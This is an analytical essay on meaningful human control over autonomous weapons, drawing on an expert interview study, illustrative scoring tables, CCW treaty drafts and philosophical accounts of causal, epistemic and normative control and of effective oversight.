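The researchers interviewed 12 experts for about two hours each: four in engineering and AI, four in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), three in philosophy and one from the military. They presented the experts with eight real or imagined systems: a car, a Reaper drone, a munition that targets radars, a tiny drone that targets people using facial recognition, a robot that follows typed prompts, a robot teammate, a computer virus, and an AI agent that spreads propaganda.

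In each round, an expert considered three of the systems and explained how, in terms of control, two were alike and differed from the third. The answer became a scale, such as one from control before use to continuous control. The expert then rated all eight systems on it from 1 to 5.

The experts produced 156 scales and 1,248 ratings. The researchers could group 111 of the scales under 17 shared headings. The most common were autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control and whether a system had a physical body, but no heading appeared in all 12 interviews. Pairs of experts averaged about 0.18 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, which is roughly the score two experts with ten scales each would get if they had three in common.

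Even experts who used the same heading could rate the systems quite differently, especially on trust, training, team membership and moral sensitivity. All the experts also rated how morally wrong each system was. On average, they rated the propaganda agent worst and the face-hunting drone second, but opinions varied widely. Some saw no fundamental difference between that drone and the munition that hunts radars. Experts often wanted more context before judging a system, such as how developers had tested it and the conditions in which people would use it.

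The study can't show that control comes in degrees, because its method turns every answer into a scale. It also can't show where a minimum should be. The sample was small, and asking people to name differences tends to produce varied answers, but the results still make it doubtful that "the amount of control" is a single quantity that an inspector could measure on a weapon. A treaty would have to specify which quantities matter and how to combine them.

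### Adding up three scores

Suppose inspectors score each sense of control from 0 to 1. A commander who knows exactly what the munition will do, including that it will attack a surrendering crew, might get 0.9 for both causal and epistemic control but 0.1 for normative control. The average is 0.63, so the weapon passes if the required average is 0.6 but fails if each score must reach 0.5.

The table compares this weapon with three others. It also includes the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores), which a very low score reduces more than it reduces an ordinary average.

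| Weapon | Causal | Epistemic | Normative | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.3 |

Weapon C has a higher average score than weapon B, although C's behaviour doesn't respond to human reasons at all. Using the geometric mean rules out C, but strong scores can still compensate for a weak one. With a threshold of 0.6, D passes, and a weapon with perfect causal and epistemic control would need only 0.22 for normative control. If one sense of control can't make up for another, the right rule is a separate minimum for each.

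Separate minimums also depend less on how inspectors design their scales. Suppose they replaced every score with its square root. The weapons would keep the same order within each sense of control, but A's average would become 0.74 and B's 0.77, putting B ahead. With separate minimums, inspectors could take the square root of each minimum too, and the same weapons would pass.

But a separate minimum of 0.5 for each sense of control would reject a weapon that scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.49, and accept one that scores 0.5 on all three. One remedy is to also require an average of at least 0.6. The second weapon would then have to improve, but its makers could choose in which sense. A higher score in one sense could make up for a lower score in another, as long as every score was at least 0.5.

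A ship's missile defence shows why some trade-offs are reasonable. A navy could require a sailor to approve each shot, or let the gun fire unless the sailor stops it. Requiring approval gives the sailor more causal control but may take too long to save the ship. The navy could choose the faster setting and compensate by narrowing the target profile and keeping friendly aircraft away, so that the crew know better what the gun will fire at. This trade-off seems reasonable, since there is nobody aboard a missile and a delay could kill the crew. It would not be reasonable if the crew had no idea whether the gun might fire at an airliner.

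The gun's normative control is harder to score. It can't respond to most moral reasons, but few are likely to arise over open water. Inspectors could give it a high score by counting only the reasons that might realistically arise there, or give it a low score based on all moral reasons and lower the threshold for use at sea. Either method is defensible, but counting only the realistic reasons and also lowering the threshold would adjust for the empty sea twice.

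### A legal line where morality has no exact point

Even if everyone agreed on what to measure, they might not find a natural place for the bar. Consider how long a munition may search after launch:

1. A search of ten minutes leaves the commander with enough control.
2. If a search of a certain length leaves enough control, one that is a second longer does too.
3. Therefore, a search of a week leaves enough control.

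The conclusion is absurd, yet it is hard to name the second that makes the difference. Some philosophers think there is an exact limit that nobody can discover. Others think that in the middle of the range there is no fact about whether the control is enough. On either view, the cases at both ends are still clear, and the difficulty of finding a limit doesn't show that a week is acceptable.

The law can set a threshold even if control is a matter of degree. Alcohol impairs drivers gradually, and the legal blood alcohol limit is 0.08% in some countries and 0.05% in many European ones, but a number is still more useful to drivers and police than an instruction not to drink too much. A treaty could likewise limit a weapon's search for targets near civilians to 30 minutes, which a commander could obey and an inspector could check.

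An exact line misclassifies some cases. A 30-minute limit on searches, for example, would forbid a 31-minute search of a nearly empty plain but allow a 29-minute search of a crowded valley. States can reduce such errors by setting different limits for different settings. Within the grey area, where best to draw the line depends on which mistake is worse. Too loose a limit in the valley could get farmers killed, which is a reason to be strict there, but too strict a limit on a ship's gun could get the ship's crew killed.

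Crootof would instead leave the principle vague and let states clarify it through practice, as they conduct legal reviews of their weapons. This avoids arbitrary numbers. But the states with the most practice would be those with the most autonomous weapons, so they would have a large say in how much control they were required to keep over those weapons.

### Whether "context-appropriate" is a standard or an escape

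The third claim, that the minimum varies with context, is similar to the idea in the diplomats' phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the Lieber Institute, the United States has argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the same premise but argue for a strict default, so the premise alone doesn't determine how demanding a rule should be.

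Words that refer to context can work as standards. Courts apply "reasonable care" to both surgeons and lorry drivers, and it is a standard because a court can reject someone's claim to have met it, and sometimes does. If each state judges for itself what its context requires, "appropriate" may mean only whatever its army decided to do.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the talks asked whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, and which facts about the context should determine how much control is necessary and when.

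The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS gave a partial answer. Under the draft, states should ensure context-appropriate control by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and by making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. A separate rule prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A state that set no time limit at all would plainly fall short of these standards, but the draft didn't specify how long was too long, or how the presence of civilians should change the limit.

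It was also unclear whether a weapon that fell short of the minimum would be prohibited. Without a prohibition, the minimum is closer to advice. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* found both a duty to ensure control and a prohibition in an earlier draft. Human Rights Watch objected that the later draft included the duty without making clear that a lack of control warranted a prohibition.

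States can also narrow such wording when they accept it. At the final session in September 2026, Turkey said that references to "control and human judgment" created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. If they created no new standards, the phrase would do little more than restate existing law. Turkey's point about constant control is reasonable, since even a strict minimum needn't require it.

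A rule for weapons could make better use of context by setting minimum controls for each broad type of use and letting circumstances only add to them. Road law in many countries works this way, since drivers may have to go slower than the speed limit on an icy road but can't exceed it on an empty one. For searches over farmland, the minimum might be a 30-minute limit and a working abort link, and during harvest someone might also have to approve each strike.

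Without such a minimum, two armies could both claim context-appropriate control over the munition in the valley. One might launch it for ten minutes at night with an operator watching for farmers, while the other might launch it for a whole day in harvest season and cite its time limit as evidence of control.

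## Which combination of the three senses makes control morally substantive

Setting a separate minimum for causal, epistemic and normative control makes sense only if people need all three. One way to test this is to look at cases where somebody has only one or two and ask whether anything important is missing.

### Cases in which something is missing

| Case | Causal | Epistemic | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
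| An officer reads out a live code word, thinking it is a drill | Yes | No | No |
| An observer on a hill can foresee a strike but not affect it | No | Yes | No |
| A weapon happens to do what a bystander wants | No | No | Only in appearance |
| A soldier lays a mine, knowing exactly what will set it off | Yes | Yes | No |
| A commander launches an opaque weapon that, unknown to her, spares people who surrender | Yes | No | Yes |
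| A retired lawyer knows a weapon will follow the good rules she helped write, but has no say in its use | No | Yes | Yes |
| A rifleman watches the person in the sights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The observer's knowledge has no effect on the strike. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as being able to set realistic goals that are not already certain to come about, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow does not control the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. The observer likewise does not control the strike, but their knowledge can still matter morally. An observer with a radio could warn the people below, and so might have control over whether they die, even without control over the weapon.

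The weapon may destroy a bridge that the bystander wants destroyed, but it would have done so even if the bystander had wanted the bridge to survive, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the bystander's wishes. Such a match need not be a coincidence. A weapon that reliably spared hospitals would do what any decent bystander wanted in nearly every situation, because both would be responding to the patients inside, but the bystander still wouldn't control it. A weapon can therefore respond to the right reasons without being under the control of everyone who shares them.

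The soldier with the mine knows that anything heavier than 150 kg will set it off, but not what will drive over it. If she also knew everything that would pass that night, including an ambulance at 3 a.m., she could take that into account when deciding whether to lay the mine, and it would hardly matter that the mine can't respond to reasons. Without that knowledge, neither she nor the mine can respond to the ambulance. Her lack of knowledge matters much more on a public road than on a guarded runway.

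The commander's opaque weapon does what it should, but she has no idea whether it will. Suppose ten types of weapon look equally good to her, only four spare people who surrender, and she happens to have one of the four. Her ignorance makes no difference to the crews she meets today, but she would have launched any of the ten, so she has taken a large risk with their lives.

The retired lawyer has no power over the attack. This need not be wrong, as long as someone else can order and stop the attack. Many people who shape a weapon are in a similar position, since they contribute knowledge or rules but give no orders.

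### Whether it is enough for a human to supply the reasons

The main positions differ most clearly over the mine. Wood, who holds that limits set before launch can give people meaningful control, could accept the mine if the soldier had chosen the place and time competently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could not accept it on a busy road, because they require the system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons.

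Wood, like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, draws on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. In Wood's thermostat example, the person who sets the thermostat "owns" its later adjustments because the thermostat is a mechanism under that person's control. So for Wood it is enough that a person who can respond to reasons sets the device up well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want something in the system to respond to the reasons that apply when the system acts.

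This makes a practical difference only if new reasons can arise between the last human decision and the explosion. A mine, for example, may lie in the ground for years after a peace treaty, when even the soldier who laid it would want it gone. Wood's demand for narrow limits would probably exclude such a mine, but the reason for a time limit is that the soldier's original reasons may stop applying. Causal control with adequate knowledge therefore seems enough only while the reasons behind the decision are likely to hold.

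The person supplying those reasons must also be able to act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone can have a large causal influence yet lack the psychological capacity to respond appropriately. They add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while some other forms of legal liability require little more than causal control.

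### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a similar set of conditions. They ask when someone who supervises an AI system can reliably reduce its risks. Their examples include university admissions and factory robots, but not weapons. The overseer needs:

- causal power, meaning the ability to make a sufficient causal difference to the system or its effects;
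- epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risks are and which action would reduce them;
- self-control, meaning the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning intentions that suit the role, in this case to reduce risks while giving other interests their due.

Causal power and epistemic access are similar to causal and epistemic control. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call it a "pseudo-option". Halting a whole production line is still a real option, even if it is unattractive.

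People can lose self-control through exhaustion, drugs or a seizure, or because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. On this account, someone who slams a stop button by reflex to save a worker still has self-control. The account describes self-control as guidance control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, but its definition seems to also require the ability to choose another course of action. Frankfurt's Jones has guidance control even though a device in his brain would stop him from choosing anything else. The stricter definition suits an overseer, who has to be able to change what happens.

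Fitting intentions are a separate condition because a capable overseer may want the wrong things. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who supervises an admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. The military equivalent is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon in an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this commander has meaningful control, while Sterz and colleagues would call the oversight ineffective. Both can be right, because people can use control for bad ends, whereas effective oversight is supposed to reduce risk.

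Self-control and fitting intentions are properties of the person, whereas normative control concerns what the weapon does. A human overseer can provide normative control only if all four conditions hold. If a tank crew surrenders, the operator must notice, want to spare them, decide to abort and have a working abort button. If each of these happened 90% of the time, independently of the others, surrendering would save the crew only about 66% of the time.

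Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. These three conditions therefore make someone answerable for an attack, but protecting the people under attack also requires good intentions.

Morally substantive control may also require authority. *What Makes Creation Human* (2026), a paper on generative AI, describes a different use of "normative control", under which an intervention must be informed, justified and made by a competent authority. A well-meaning hacker who took over the munition to protect the farmers might have the power, knowledge and self-control but lack the authority.

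### Schwarz's doubts about control over AI weapons

Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that people can meet conditions like these when AI selects or recommends targets, and argues that AI weapons erode the abilities needed to meet them. Schwarz also starts from Fischer and Ravizza. A moral agent must see herself as one, living among people with values and expectations. She must know enough to foresee the likely outcomes, and she must make the decision herself, free from duress or undue influence.

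People who work with fast machines tend to rely on quick, automatic reasoning rather than deliberation, and this kind of reasoning ignores doubts and missing evidence. They also tend to credit opaque machines with intentions and expertise. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might help, but points out that frequent software updates can leave operators with an outdated understanding of how the system works.

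Operators also lack knowledge about a recogniser that they might have about a human colleague. A subordinate may know a commander's prejudices, and so can challenge an order that puts people with darker skin at greater risk. If a recogniser creates the same risk because of its training data, the operator may be unable to tell.

Speed can also undermine control. Schwarz quotes a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener wrote that being able to change a machine's course is not enough, because we may "lack information on which to base consideration of such an action". By the time people have the information, it may be too late to act.

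All this rests on a broader claim that technology is never neutral. A targeting screen, for example, influences what its user notices and which actions seem reasonable. If so, a weapon can impair the person who is supposed to control it, and adding a careful human to the system may not work as planned.

Sterz and colleagues describe some of the same dangers. Long experience with a reliable system can lead to "learned carelessness", and an overseer who must write a report after every override may stop overriding. But they treat these as problems that better design, training and working conditions can reduce. Schwarz, however, concludes that nobody can guarantee the conditions for moral agency with such weapons.

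That conclusion sets a very high standard, since nobody can guarantee that a frightened rifleman will think clearly either. One of Schwarz's examples, the story of the tanks and the cloudy skies, is probably a legend. The better evidence on automation bias shows that people often defer to machines, but at widely varying rates. Armies could also stop updating a weapon's software during an operation, so that operators had time to learn how the weapon behaves.

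The point about speed is harder to answer. Militaries want these systems largely because they act faster than the enemy. Giving operators time to think would give up part of that advantage, so militaries are under pressure to remove the conditions that control depends on, even if engineers know how to preserve them.

Schwarz thinks meaningful human control, as a legal concept, can preserve a minimum of human involvement. But in an earlier post on the Red Cross's law blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Schwarz warns against confusing the legal concept with moral agency. An operator could do everything a treaty required and still not make a moral decision about the attack.

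### Dividing control between several people

In a large military operation, perhaps nobody has all three kinds of control. An engineer knows how the weapon works, a commander has the power to launch it, and a lookout can see whether anyone has surrendered.

Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, but only if each has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. For simplicity, they leave out group responsibility, though they say their definition could include it. The tracing condition also requires one person to understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

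Chin and colleagues are more permissive and say a group can be in control without a single chain of command. Their examples include Nicolas Bourbaki, a name under which a group of mathematicians began publishing in the 1930s. The members shared a goal, met regularly and criticised every draft together.

For a group to be in control, its members must be connected in the right way. According to Chin and colleagues, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In the valley, the lookout might see a crew surrender, the commander might decide to spare them, and the operator might send the abort command. If the lookout's radio is broken, the crew will die even if all three do their jobs conscientiously.

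Chin and colleagues also require the goals of the different parts to fit together. If an army paid engineers according to how many tanks their recogniser found, the engineers might meet their goal without ever testing whether it mistook harvesters for tanks, and the commander could get a weapon that attacked farmers.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make a similar point about organisations. If members' roles don't fit together, information that one member passes on may never reach the person who needs it. They distinguish "operators", who contribute directly to what an organisation does, from "enablers", such as designers and safety managers, who make that work possible. In one of their examples, a machine injures a factory worker because safety managers failed to put crucial protections in place. The operators did their jobs and are not to blame, but the factory lacked adequate control.

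Devitt broadly defines meaningful human control as an operator's direct oversight of a system and ability to intervene, and proposes replacing it with "meaningful human command", which would shift attention to the commander. A focus on command suits a munition that nobody can recall, but the commander still needs to hear from the engineer about the harvesters.

Designers, commanders and operators can hold causal, epistemic and normative control separately, as a spotter and a gun crew already do. What each person knows must reach someone who is able, willing and authorised to act on it while there is still time. Someone must also check that these connections exist. That person need not operate the weapon but should be able to delay its launch. This arrangement keeps the most useful part of the tracing condition without requiring one person to know everything.

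### Control gaps and the purpose of control

How much control people need also depends on why they need it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that the problem with these machines is unacceptable risk, not a lack of people to blame. A "control gap", the shortfall between the control a machine has and the control it should imitate, can exist before anything goes wrong. Conversely, there is no control gap when a careful driver causes an accident because the sun is in her eyes, since society accepts that level of risk.

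In their later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that people have a duty to close such gaps, and give four ways to do it. The valley examples are invented.

| Way to close the gap | In the valley |
|---|---|
| Make the machine a moral agent | A munition that understands why it should spare people |
| Give people meaningful control | A radio link and an attentive operator |
| Use safety engineering | A smaller warhead |
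| Change the conditions of use | No launches during the harvest |

A moral agent or an attentive operator would add control, while a smaller warhead or a ban on launches during harvest would reduce the need for it. Meaningful human control is therefore only one remedy for a control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also allow for a stricter limit on risk from machines than from people, so a munition that made slightly fewer mistakes than soldiers might still have a control gap.

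A risk can be unacceptable without a control gap, although Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat the two as the same thing. A commander who deliberately attacks a village poses an unacceptable risk while having excellent control over the weapon. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that the commander isn't responsive enough to moral reasons. But they also call moral control an ability, and this commander may have the ability and choose not to use it. It is clearer to say that the commander has enough control but the wrong intentions.

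Suppose that in 1,000 hour-long attacks, the munition would kill 20 crews who had surrendered. An operator with a radio link who saved three-quarters of them would reduce this to five. Now suppose that ten six-minute flights replaced each hour-long one, and someone watched the valley and stopped further launches after a surrender. This might reduce the number to about two, because the munition would have a tenth as long to find a crew that had surrendered. If the highest acceptable number were three, only the short flights would close the control gap, even though nobody could intervene during a flight.

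Someone who cares only about preventing wrongful deaths should then choose the short flights. Someone who wants a person to answer for each attack could accept either method if the commander had enough power, knowledge and self-control. But someone who wants a human to decide whether each crew lives, the role Amoroso and Tamburrini call "moral agency enactor", has a reason to prefer the operator, even though about three more crews would be killed.

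Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that policies to reduce the risks of military AI need a careful classification of the ways people can control it. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where Davidovic works, the classification should cover the purposes of human involvement as well as its types and targets. For a ship's gun that fires only at missiles, well-chosen settings might serve most of these purposes, because a missile has no one aboard whose life could be spared. In the valley, a state would have to decide whether having an operator consider each crew was worth losing the lives that shorter flights would save.
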